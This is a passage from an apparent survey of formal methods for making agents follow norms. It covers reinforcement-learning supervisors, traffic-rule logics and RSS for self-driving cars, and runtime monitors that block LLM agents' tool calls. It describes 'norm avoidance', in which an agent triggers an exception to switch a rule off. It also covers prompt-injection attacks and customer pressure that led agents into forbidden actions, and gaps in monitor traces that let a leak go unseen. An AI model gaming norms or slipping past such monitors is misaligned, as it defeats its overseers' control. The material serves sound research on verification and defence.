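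This equal treatment fails to capture contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and, failing that, ought to do *b*. Because it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do *a* implies a prohibition on everything else. The agent therefore receives the same punishment for *b* as for any other alternative to *a*, and has no ethical reason to prefer *b*. A later paper, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), adapts a method from safe reinforcement learning to minimise penalties for violations, and reports case studies in which the method captures these obligations.

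Neufeld tested the second reward on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost. Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent, and further rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. After 9,000 training games, 1,000 test games gave these results:

| What the agent learned from | Supervisor active in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
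|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score and violations | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and violations | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts but severely hurt its play. With training alone, the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. Combining the two produced the most wins and the highest score, because the learner had planned around the norm and the supervisor caught its remaining mistakes. In the large maze, the agent ate 21 ghosts in 1,000 games with the combination, compared with 43 with the supervisor alone.

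Strict priority worked on the small grid but failed in the large maze, where the learner had to estimate values from a few features of the state. In the maze, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not break any rules.

### Errors in the labels

The prover reasons correctly from the facts it receives, so many of the remaining errors arise when a program translates the game into logical terms. In the 2021 vegetarian tests, Pac-Man ate a protected ghost although the supervisor had detected no violation. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved into a power pellet's cell at the same time. When the prover checked the move, the ghost was not yet labelled "scared", so the rule against eating it did not apply. The game then made the ghost scared before it determined which one was eaten.

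Neufeld and colleagues found the cause in the log and added a norm against entering such cells when a ghost is near. This shows why a readable norm base is useful, although someone had to notice the failure first.

Small differences in a definition can also change which moves the prover allows. In the 2021 paper, a ghost is in north range if it is at most one cell from the cell to the north. The 2022 paper defines the range as a distance of one from that cell, which, read literally, excludes a ghost already in it. The prover could then allow Pac-Man to move onto the ghost.

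The learner's description of the state may not match the one used by the logic. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts in the large maze, the learner went on avoiding ghosts of both colours. Its features recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour, so it could not learn the distinction in the norm. With separate features for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game, up from 0.018.

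All these errors occurred in a game where every position is known exactly. A delivery robot would have to infer from a camera whether something is a pedestrian and whether it is in range. Neufeld and colleagues accept that in complex settings the supervisor can only be as accurate as the agent's representation of its surroundings.

### Duties derived from expected value

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm improves a policy one action at a time while keeping a norm satisfied. They express their norms in expected act utilitarianism, a logic that, like the one used for the hospital robots, builds on John Horty's work and concerns what an agent brings about. An action's quality is its expected value, assuming the agent makes the best choices afterwards. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds whenever the agent acts optimally.

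This fixes the flaw in the standard account that Horty's gambling example exposed. If money is all that matters, the gambler now has a duty to bet only if the chance of winning is above one half.

The content φ can include a probability, such as the 0.85 chance from the earlier example of avoiding a hazard. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, a model checker can calculate that probability, and the algorithm repeats the calculation as the policy changes.

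This procedure does not use the part of the logic that derives duties. That part would need a second utility function to represent the ethics, and Makarova and Abbas never build one. The designer writes φ directly, and the convergence proof does not use the logic of agency. Makarova and Abbas also suspect that no ordinary reward function could express some of these formulas. Defining the utility would then require a logical formula, which they recognise as circular because the logic is supposed to derive the duty from that utility.

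The logic gives the learner a precise, checkable threshold, but policy improvement may stop too early. In one test, the norm required at least a 0.3 probability of reaching a certain state. The version without random exploration stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best permitted policy was worth 78.71.

### Duties inferred from ranked reasons

A supervisor that filters single moves can enforce "do not push anyone", but fulfilling a duty to rescue somebody takes a sequence of moves. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, separates the two kinds of duty. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water if the agent collides with them, and anyone in the water soon drowns unless the agent helps.

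The agent reasons with default rules, again following Horty:

- If a person is in the water, that is a reason to rescue them.
- If a person is on the bridge, that is a reason not to push them off.

If the agent cannot satisfy both rules, the higher-priority rule determines its duty. A "shield" can enforce a prohibition by blocking the forbidden actions, as the Pac-Man supervisor does. If the duty is to rescue someone, a separately trained neural network controls the agent until the person is safe.

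The agent learns its rules from feedback. If it walks past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds the rule. It can learn priorities the same way. The experiments tested a prototype and compared it with an agent that uses ethical rewards. The prototype learned its reasons and acted on the resulting duties. But the judge was itself a rule-based program, so these tests show that the agent can recover rules somebody has already written. Human judges might disagree with each other, or correct the same behaviour for different reasons.

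Ranking reasons also leaves out how likely each outcome is. Dargasz suggests that an agent that ranks rescue first is arguably justified in pushing one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. That surely depends on whether the agent can reach the drowning person in time. The ranking produces the same result whether the chance of doing so is 99 percent or zero, and Dargasz discusses this neglect of probabilities as a problem for the framework.

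### Advisers who argue about exceptions

Several advisers guide π-NoCCHIO, the agent in Alcaraz's thesis. They represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and they may disagree. The system builds on Neufeld's norm-guided learner but replaces its defeasible rules with graphs of arguments.

Each norm applies by default, and facts about the situation supply arguments against it. For example, "there is a patient on board" could defeat a ban on speeding, and "the patient is in no danger" could defeat that exception and restore the ban. A symbolic reasoner works out which norms still apply in the current state, and the learner trains under the advisers' supervision.

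People write the norms, and the extraction algorithm described earlier supplies the exceptions. Alcaraz evaluates the components separately, training the learner in four simulated taxi environments while recording its reward and violations, and comparing the extraction algorithm with a standard classifier on several datasets.

The work also uncovered a failure that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about an exception that switches a norm off. A delivery robot that is allowed to cross fast to get out of an ambulance's way could learn to call an ambulance. It would never violate the norm, so a prover would not penalize it and a violation log would record nothing. The thesis proposes countermeasures and tests them in cases that differ in, for example, whether the agent could have reached its goal by a fully compliant route.

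Defeasible logic allows the exceptions that make norms reasonable, but a reward-maximising agent has an incentive to exploit them. The Pac-Man agent that is permitted to eat any ghost after its first violation has a similar opportunity, although the log at least records that first violation.

### Norms as degrees of compliance

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, go in the opposite direction and turn norms into numbers. Each norm i gets a function φᵢ that is zero or positive if the current state and action satisfy the norm. If they violate it, φᵢ is negative, and its size measures how badly. The total deviation is

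Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the norm's importance. A filter then replaces the policy's action u_base with the action u that minimises

‖u − u_base‖² + ηΨ

The first term keeps the correction small, and η sets the strength of the norms. Unlike a prover that only permits or forbids actions, this method can distinguish a slight breach from a serious one, and it works on continuous quantities such as speed. The paper also applies it to whole courses of action by subtracting expected future deviation from expected reward. In the paper's reported illustrative results, regulated agents stay within bounds while conventional controllers drift outside them.

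Batzorig and colleagues describe the filter as changing the original action only as much as needed to make it acceptable, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the result is acceptable. Suppose the delivery robot's policy chooses 3 metres per second at a crossing where the limit is 1.5, and the norm has an importance of 1. With η = 1, the best compromise is 2.5 metres per second, which is still above the limit. The robot obeys the limit only if η is at least 3, and a policy that chose a higher speed would need a larger η.

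The framework also defines a "conscience score", Σ αᵢφᵢ, in which a large surplus on one norm can hide the violation of another. With equal weights of 1, values of 5 for privacy and −2 for safety give a positive score of 3 despite the safety violation. The deviation Ψ ignores surpluses, so it still registers the violation, with a value of 2.

The numbers make the labelling problem harder in one respect. With the Pac-Man supervisor, a designer has to decide when a ghost counts as "in range", but with this filter the designer also has to decide how far out of range it is and how many units of distance are as bad as one unit of lost privacy.

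## Specifications for self-driving cars

The same labelling problem arises with self-driving cars on public roads. Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance and not to brake abruptly without reason, but it leaves terms such as "safe distance" vague, partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. A car's computer needs numbers, and engineers have used both families of framework to supply them, in far more detail than in the simulated city where Svegliato and colleagues tested their moral constraints.

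### Motorway rules as formulas

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic, which has operators for stretches of time. They collected the rules from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, before defining its terms and writing the formula. The rule on following distance is:

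G( sameLane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3](cutIn ∧ P¬cutIn) → safeDistance )

Here, G means "at every moment from now on", O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last 3 seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". O and P do not stand for obligation and permission. The car must therefore always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last 3 seconds.

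If the car drives at v metres per second and the vehicle ahead at u, the safe distance is:

v² / (2 × 10) − u² / (2 × 10.5) + 0.3v

The safe distance is the car's braking distance, minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the car covers in a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The team assumed that the car can brake at 10 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10.5 m/s². If both drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres.

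Other vague terms became thresholds in the same way:

- Braking is abrupt, on an empty lane, if the car slows by more than 2 m/s².
- A car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less.
- A car impedes traffic if it has no slow vehicle ahead and drives at least 54 km/h below the speed it could lawfully and safely reach.

The team then checked several seconds of recorded driving for each of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 62.9 percent always kept the safe distance, 77.9 percent obeyed the speed limits, and 36.6 percent obeyed all eight rules tested. These percentages imply that fewer than 2 percent of vehicles broke more than one rule, so tailgaters and speeders were mostly different drivers. Three rules were never broken, but only because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or met congestion.

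The distance test was lenient on the human drivers because it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer. With a reaction time of 1 second, the safe distance at 108 km/h would be 32 metres, and more of the drivers would have failed.

The printed definition of unnecessary braking also contains an error. It has the form "if the car is slowing, then …", which is automatically true of any car that isn't slowing, so a car that is speeding up counts as braking unnecessarily. The software evidently used a different definition, since 94.9 percent of vehicles passed.

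In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the method to junctions. They required a car at a stop sign to stand still for 3 seconds within a metre of the line. About 90 percent of vehicles at two recorded junctions complied, which is low given that most of them never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Offenders rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on or just beyond it. The junction rules leave out pedestrians and cyclists, the people a car can most easily injure, and assume an unobstructed view.

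### When two rules conflict

A trajectory either satisfies such a formula or violates it. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line, the formulas do not specify which rule the car should break. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem for nuTonomy's cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. An outcome is the complete movement of everyone in the scene. A rule against speeding can multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess speed, so that a car that has to speed does so briefly and by a small amount. The designer ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better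 on some rule of higher priority.

In one example, an obstacle stands in the car's lane and the car has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The designer gives avoiding blockage the highest priority and a short path the lowest, but has not ranked lane keeping against clearance. Trajectory a is worse than all the others because it is blocked, and d is worse than c because it is longer. Neither b nor c is better than the other, because b stays in the lane with less clearance while c crosses the line to leave more. If the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping, c is best; otherwise, if lane keeping ranks higher, b is best.

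Censi and colleagues prove that three changes preserve every strict preference a rulebook already contains: ranking an unranked pair of rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score (for example, a weighted sum), and adding a new rule at the bottom. A government could therefore publish the highest-ranked rules and let manufacturers complete the rulebook. The theorem is less helpful after an accident reveals a missing safety rule, because that rule belongs near the top, where adding it can reverse existing preferences.

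nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. The team estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They wanted public debate and regulation to settle the priorities for safety and liability.

One of their experiments shows why. The planner of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s receives false data showing that two vehicles have appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them on the wrong side of the road in the car's own lane. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 metres to stop. If all collisions count equally, it swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to brake. If collisions for which it is at fault have higher priority, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

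The second ranking protects a driver who has done nothing wrong. But because the priority is lexicographic, a gentle collision that is the car's fault counts as worse than a blameless one at any speed. The ranking also requires a definition of fault, which the rulebook does not give.

### A safe distance and a definition of blame

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed a formal model of safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by test driving. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and every change to the planning software would mean starting again.

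RSS interprets the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't seize the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

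- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it accelerates during that time.
- b is the least that the rear car then brakes.
- B is the most that the front car brakes.

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. With the motorway study's values (ρ = 0.3, a = 5, b = 10, B = 10.5) and both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the distance is 9 + 0.23 + 49.61 − 42.86, or about 16 metres. This is 5 metres more than under the motorway rule, because RSS allows for the rear car to be accelerating when the front car brakes. Changing the parameters can have a much larger effect, since the safe distance rises to 66 metres if the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 5 m/s².

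Once the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time and must then brake at *b* or harder. The safe distance is just long enough for this response to prevent a crash. Cars always get too close before they collide, so a car that always responds this way never hits another from behind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and extends the proof to compiled code.

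The guarantee holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this as an assume-guarantee structure. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops in almost no distance, and the rear car would have needed 59 metres instead of 16. Setting B extremely high would cover this case, but every car would then have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible.

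RSS guarantees that a car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from swerving into it. RSS prevents all collisions only if every road user follows the rules.

The definition of blame also has an awkward consequence. Whoever fails to respond properly to a dangerous situation is responsible for the crash, and the front car responds properly only if it brakes no harder than B. If regulators set B at 8 m/s², a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to save a child and is hit from behind would be responsible.

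*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in deontic logic, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The original RSS has equations but no logic for deriving further duties from its rules. The paper also treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

### Distributing risk among road users

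RSS accounts for the worst that other drivers may reasonably do, but not for how likely it is. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses probabilities instead. Its planner generates many short trajectories at each time step and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and a formula fitted to US crash data estimates the harm from speed, mass, angle and area of impact. The formula ignores age, gender and damage to property.

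If any trajectories keep risk below a maximum acceptable level and meet the other requirements, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If none do, it considers only risk. The risk cost is:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
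- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- J_R, the responsibility term, is Σ rᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is a person's risk and rᵢ, from 0 up to but not including 1, is their responsibility for it.

The published formula ends with J_B instead of J_R, which would cancel the first term, but the surrounding explanation makes it clear that J_R was intended. The team gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations and left the final weights to public debate.

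The equality term can make someone worse off without helping anybody, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one trajectory gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.04, and another gives both a risk of 0.04. With weights of 1, the Bayes and equality terms add up to 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055 for the first and 0.04 + 0 = 0.04 for the second, so the planner picks the second if everything else is equal.

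A more serious fault is that the responsibility term, J_R, can reward the planner for endangering a responsible person. Geisslinger and colleagues say that using the weight w_B twice ensures that the planner never tries to increase such a person's risk without any benefit, but J_B divides by the number of road users and J_R does not. With ten road users, a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.5 adds 0.1 times their risk to the cost through J_B and subtracts 0.5 times their risk through J_R, so endangering them further would lower the combined cost of the two terms. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix this.

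The simulations did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The team ran 2,000 scenarios with their planner, a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group:

| Road users | Ethical planner compared with the selfish one |
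|---|---|
| The self-driving car | similar risk |
| All other road users | significantly lower risk |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | significantly lower risk, though still the highest of any group |

These figures come from the same risk model that the ethical planner uses to minimise risk, so they partly show that the optimisation worked. The harm in simulated crashes is a more independent test. It broadly matched the pattern, but the ethical planner's advantage for vulnerable road users shrank, and the two planners caused them similar harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

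Geisslinger (2024) used an experiment on people's preferences to set the weights in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. Such results may depend on how the questions are framed. The dissertation cites research in which people agree that self-driving cars should minimise overall risk but prefer a car that puts their own safety first.

More recent work also focuses on risk but uses it differently in planning. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose a target speed and position on the road, with a cost function based on collision probability and harm. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the car's viewpoint and from that of any other road user.

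### The same manoeuvre in each specification

| Specification | How it represents a manoeuvre | How it handles uncertainty | How it settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | a trajectory that satisfies or violates each rule | fixed assumptions about braking and reaction times | exceptions written into the rules |
| Rulebook | an outcome with a violation score for each rule | left to the scoring functions | priority order, with some pairs unranked |
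| RSS | limits on acceleration and braking | worst case within assumed bounds | the strictest limit applies, with right-of-way rules at junctions |
| Ethical planner | a trajectory with a risk for each road user | predicted probabilities | weighted sum, with a maximum acceptable risk |

Suppose a car could overtake a cyclist with only a narrow gap between them. Under RSS, the gap is either safe or unsafe, and the car may pass as soon as it is safe. The ethical planner instead compares the cyclist's risk with the time saved, so it may wait behind the cyclist even when passing would be lawful. This comparison requires good predictions. If a neural network underestimates how often cyclists swerve, the planner will underestimate the risk of overtaking. RSS does not use that estimate. Its parameters can also be wrong, but there are few of them and a regulator can read them.

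### What regulators ask for

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that the car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software but not bad decisions by a system that works as designed. In 2022 the engineering body IEEE partly filled this gap with IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model should consider. It does not set the values of those assumptions, so a manufacturer still has to justify its choice of B.

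Legislators have written broader requirements. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires driverless cars to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. The first requirement is a lexicographic priority, which a rulebook can state directly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Judging by the German motorway recordings, this standard must be stricter than average driving.

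Much of the translation from law to logic remains to be done. The October 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* cites a system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. The ethical planner was also far from deployment when the Technical University of Munich announced it (TUM, 2023). The university had validated it only in simulation but planned to test it on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

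### Is this ethics or only legal safety?

A car can obey every formula in this section and still behave badly, because traffic rules describe lawful driving and RSS is mainly about who causes an accident, not how much people suffer in it. Maierhofer and colleagues, in their work on junctions, also object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from national law.

The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to avoid accidents that other people cause, which goes beyond avoiding blame. However, the formal version applies only if some manoeuvre avoids the collision entirely without causing another. If every option ends in a crash, as in the nuTonomy experiment, the rule does not require the car to choose the least severe one.

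A better reply is that ordinary safety decisions are already ethical ones. Geisslinger's dissertation gives the example of a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving towards the lorry increases it for the car's passengers. Both positions may be lawful, and any planner has to pick one, whether or not its designers have thought about fairness. This reply supports the ethical planner and rulebooks that score harm more than it supports RSS and the traffic formulas, which would accept either position as long as the distances were safe.

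## Formal rules for language-model agents

The specifications for cars start from a short list of quantities, such as speeds, distances and collision probabilities, but no such list exists for an agent built on a large language model. The model chooses each step by writing text, some of which calls tools, which are programs that send an email, query a database or move money. Nobody can list in advance the situations the agent will meet, and most of its behavior comes from training and from instructions in ordinary language.

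Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, treat a language-model agent as a program whose code is spread across prompts, tools, memory and policies. They name three differences from ordinary software. The agent may rewrite its own plans, memory or code as it runs. The terms in a rule may have no fixed test, as when a fallible model has to decide whether food is "rotten". And the same run can have several descriptions that lead to different verdicts. The essay sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

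### A trace, a logic and a vocabulary

Their specifications have three parts. An abstract model represents each run as a trace, which is a log of events in order. A logic states which traces are acceptable. The designer supplies the predicates separately for each field. Different rules call for different logics:

| Rule | Logic |
|---|---|
| The agent retrieves an order only after authenticating that customer | linear temporal logic |
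| A sub-agent never starts with more permissions than the agent that created it | permission logic |
| The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε | probabilistic temporal logic |
| The agent drops a belief once it has seen evidence against it | a logic of knowledge and belief |

Barke and Murali found the first three kinds of rule in existing work. The last is their own suggestion.

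A monitor is a program that checks the trace as it grows. In one example, a shop's agent looks up an order, checks the returns policy and then tries to refund $127. The trace shows that the customer has not yet shipped the item back, so the monitor blocks the refund and the agent asks for confirmation of the return. Designers can find some faults before the agent runs, such as a system that has a refund tool but no way to check whether an item has arrived. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system that contains a large language model as currently impractical, and recommends monitoring as a complement.

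A monitor's verdict on a run depends on how the trace records it. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between, and an agent that holds a file passes the work to a sub-agent, which also acquires the file. The monitor will report a violation if the trace records the first agent's release after the sub-agent finishes, but not if it records the release before the sub-agent starts.

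The log can also omit relevant actions. If it records only reading and sending email, an agent can leak a password between the two without breaking any rule about them. One remedy is to forbid every action that the designer has not listed. Like the 2006 proposal for hospital robots, this requires an action to be shown permissible before the agent may take it.

### A complete rule for client data

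Suppose an accounting firm's agent can read files and send email, and must never send a client's data outside the firm without recorded consent. In the style of the motorway rules, this is:

G ∀m, r, c: ( send(m, r) ∧ outside(r) ∧ about(m, c) → (¬withdraw(c) S consent(c)) )

G again means "at every moment from now on", ∀ means "for every", and S means "since". The formula means that whenever the agent sends a message m containing data about client c to a recipient r outside the firm, c must have consented and not withdrawn consent since.

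If a client named Lee consents at 9:00 and withdraws consent at 11:00, the agent may send Lee's tax return to a bank at 10:00 but not at 12:00. The two calls are identical, so a filter that checks only the current call cannot tell them apart. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in which consent lapses after 24 hours. On a log they wrote for the test, their monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent, rejected one after 48 hours, and accepted another after the client consented again.

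A more detailed formula can close some gaps in the rule. Under the current version, Lee's consent to share data with a bank also covers an insurer. Replacing consent(c) with consent(c, r), and withdraw(c) with withdraw(c, r), ties the consent to one recipient, r.

Other gaps concern meaning, and adding an operator can't close them. A program can decide whether a recipient is "outside" by comparing email addresses. It can tell that a message is "about" Lee if it contains Lee's account number, but less easily if it mentions that "the bakery on Mill Street can't pay its staff this month". If Lee writes "do whatever you think best", somebody has to judge whether that is consent. The monitor doesn't check these answers, so if the bakery email is wrongly labeled as not about Lee, the monitor will let it through.

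Designers can have a language model make these judgements, either by asking it about each trace or by having it write a small test program in advance. In *RvLLM* (2025), experts define predicates such as InRailway(x) and describe each one in ordinary language. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that language models label single propositions very accurately, and that the wording of a rule about time may affect how well they evaluate it. This supports using a model to label propositions and a logic to combine the labels. Barke and Murali call such predicates "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". They also know of no general framework for recording how the predicates relate, for example that rotten food is never safe to eat.

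### Blocking a tool call before it runs

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a rule language with operators such as Before and After. One of its rules lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up a user by email and found that this user owns the order. When the model generates a tool call, a solver checks whether the trace with that call added could still satisfy every rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

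They tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules:

| Model | Tasks | Runs with violations, no rules enforced | Runs with violations, Agent-C | Tasks completed, no rules enforced | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 7.0% | 0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 30.0% | 0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
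| GPT-5 | retail | 8.1% | 0% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 28.7% | 0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 62.3% | 0% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 64.7% | 0% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In another 17 retail tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to do something the rules forbade. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 4 tasks and carried out the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, it carried out none of the harmful requests.

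The zero violation rates follow from the design, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules. The completion rates are more informative because they show that the agents could still do their work when calls were blocked, although part of the gain comes from counting any run that breaks a rule as a failure. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without Agent-C.

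The guarantee applies to the formulas, which can differ from the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so on its own it would allow a refund to somebody else's card. When the policy requires the customer's confirmation, the agent records it by calling a tool that Kamath and colleagues added. The solver can check that the agent made this call, but not whether the customer agreed.

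Enforcement also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without rules.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025) is an earlier language with much simpler rules, each consisting of a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, it must ask the user. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, however, tasks with AgentSpec took 409 seconds, probably because the model had to retry after a blocked call.

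### False alarms

AgentSpec stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task in the test set. Without it, the robot had completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule covered 96 hazardous scenarios by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. When a language model wrote the rules instead, one of them banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

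Wang and colleagues also gave a coding agent 750 instructions, all of them risky. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, but the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs (17 percent) harmless.

Kekatos and colleagues measured false alarms by checking recorded runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against five general rules they wrote. The rules require earlier approval for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. They flagged 70.1 percent of 1,931 successful attacks, in which planted text had misled the agent, and 29.3 percent of 123 harmless runs, which is far too many for automatic blocking.

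Much of this comes from that benchmark's recordings, in which the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the rules flag every payment and every email. In a different benchmark, whose policy tells the agent to ask first, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs. A consent rule would work better there, although those recordings include no attacks to detect.

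A more specific rule allows a transfer if the payee has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. This reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 on 25 harmless banking runs, but the share of successful attacks detected also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

The labels in this study came from matching parts of tool names, which is a crude way to define a predicate. The list of approval words includes "grant", so a tool that grants a stranger access to a house counts as an approval. The list also includes "otp", for one-time password, so a tool named "turn_on_hotplate" would count as one too.

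Better labels would not enable the rules to detect every harm. On a third set of recordings, the general rules flagged 23.6 percent of 301 unsafe runs and 16.3 percent of 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe runs involved bad advice, misinformation or leaked private details, where the harm is in the text and the sequence of events looks normal.

### Formal Raising

A monitor acts on an already trained agent, but Drechsler and Plump (2026) want formal ethical properties to guide all of an AI system's development, from its training examples to its choice of actions. Their paper's title, *Formal Raising*, refers to "model raising", a proposal to teach a model values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards.

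Each property has a priority or is a hard rule. In an example hierarchy, protection of life has a priority of 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40, while non-discrimination is a hard rule. To compare two actions, the program first rejects one that breaks a hard rule if the other does not. It then compares their violations lexicographically, counting those at the highest priority level first and moving to a lower level only to break a tie. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth violates protection of life and lying violates only truthfulness, so the program prefers the lie. The rules need no explicit exception for lying to save a life, and the record still shows the lie as a violation.

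If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the model is undetermined. Drechsler and Plump propose using these ties to find gaps in the properties and to write new training examples. They also suggest turning the program's verdicts into examples of good and bad conduct, or into part of the training objective.

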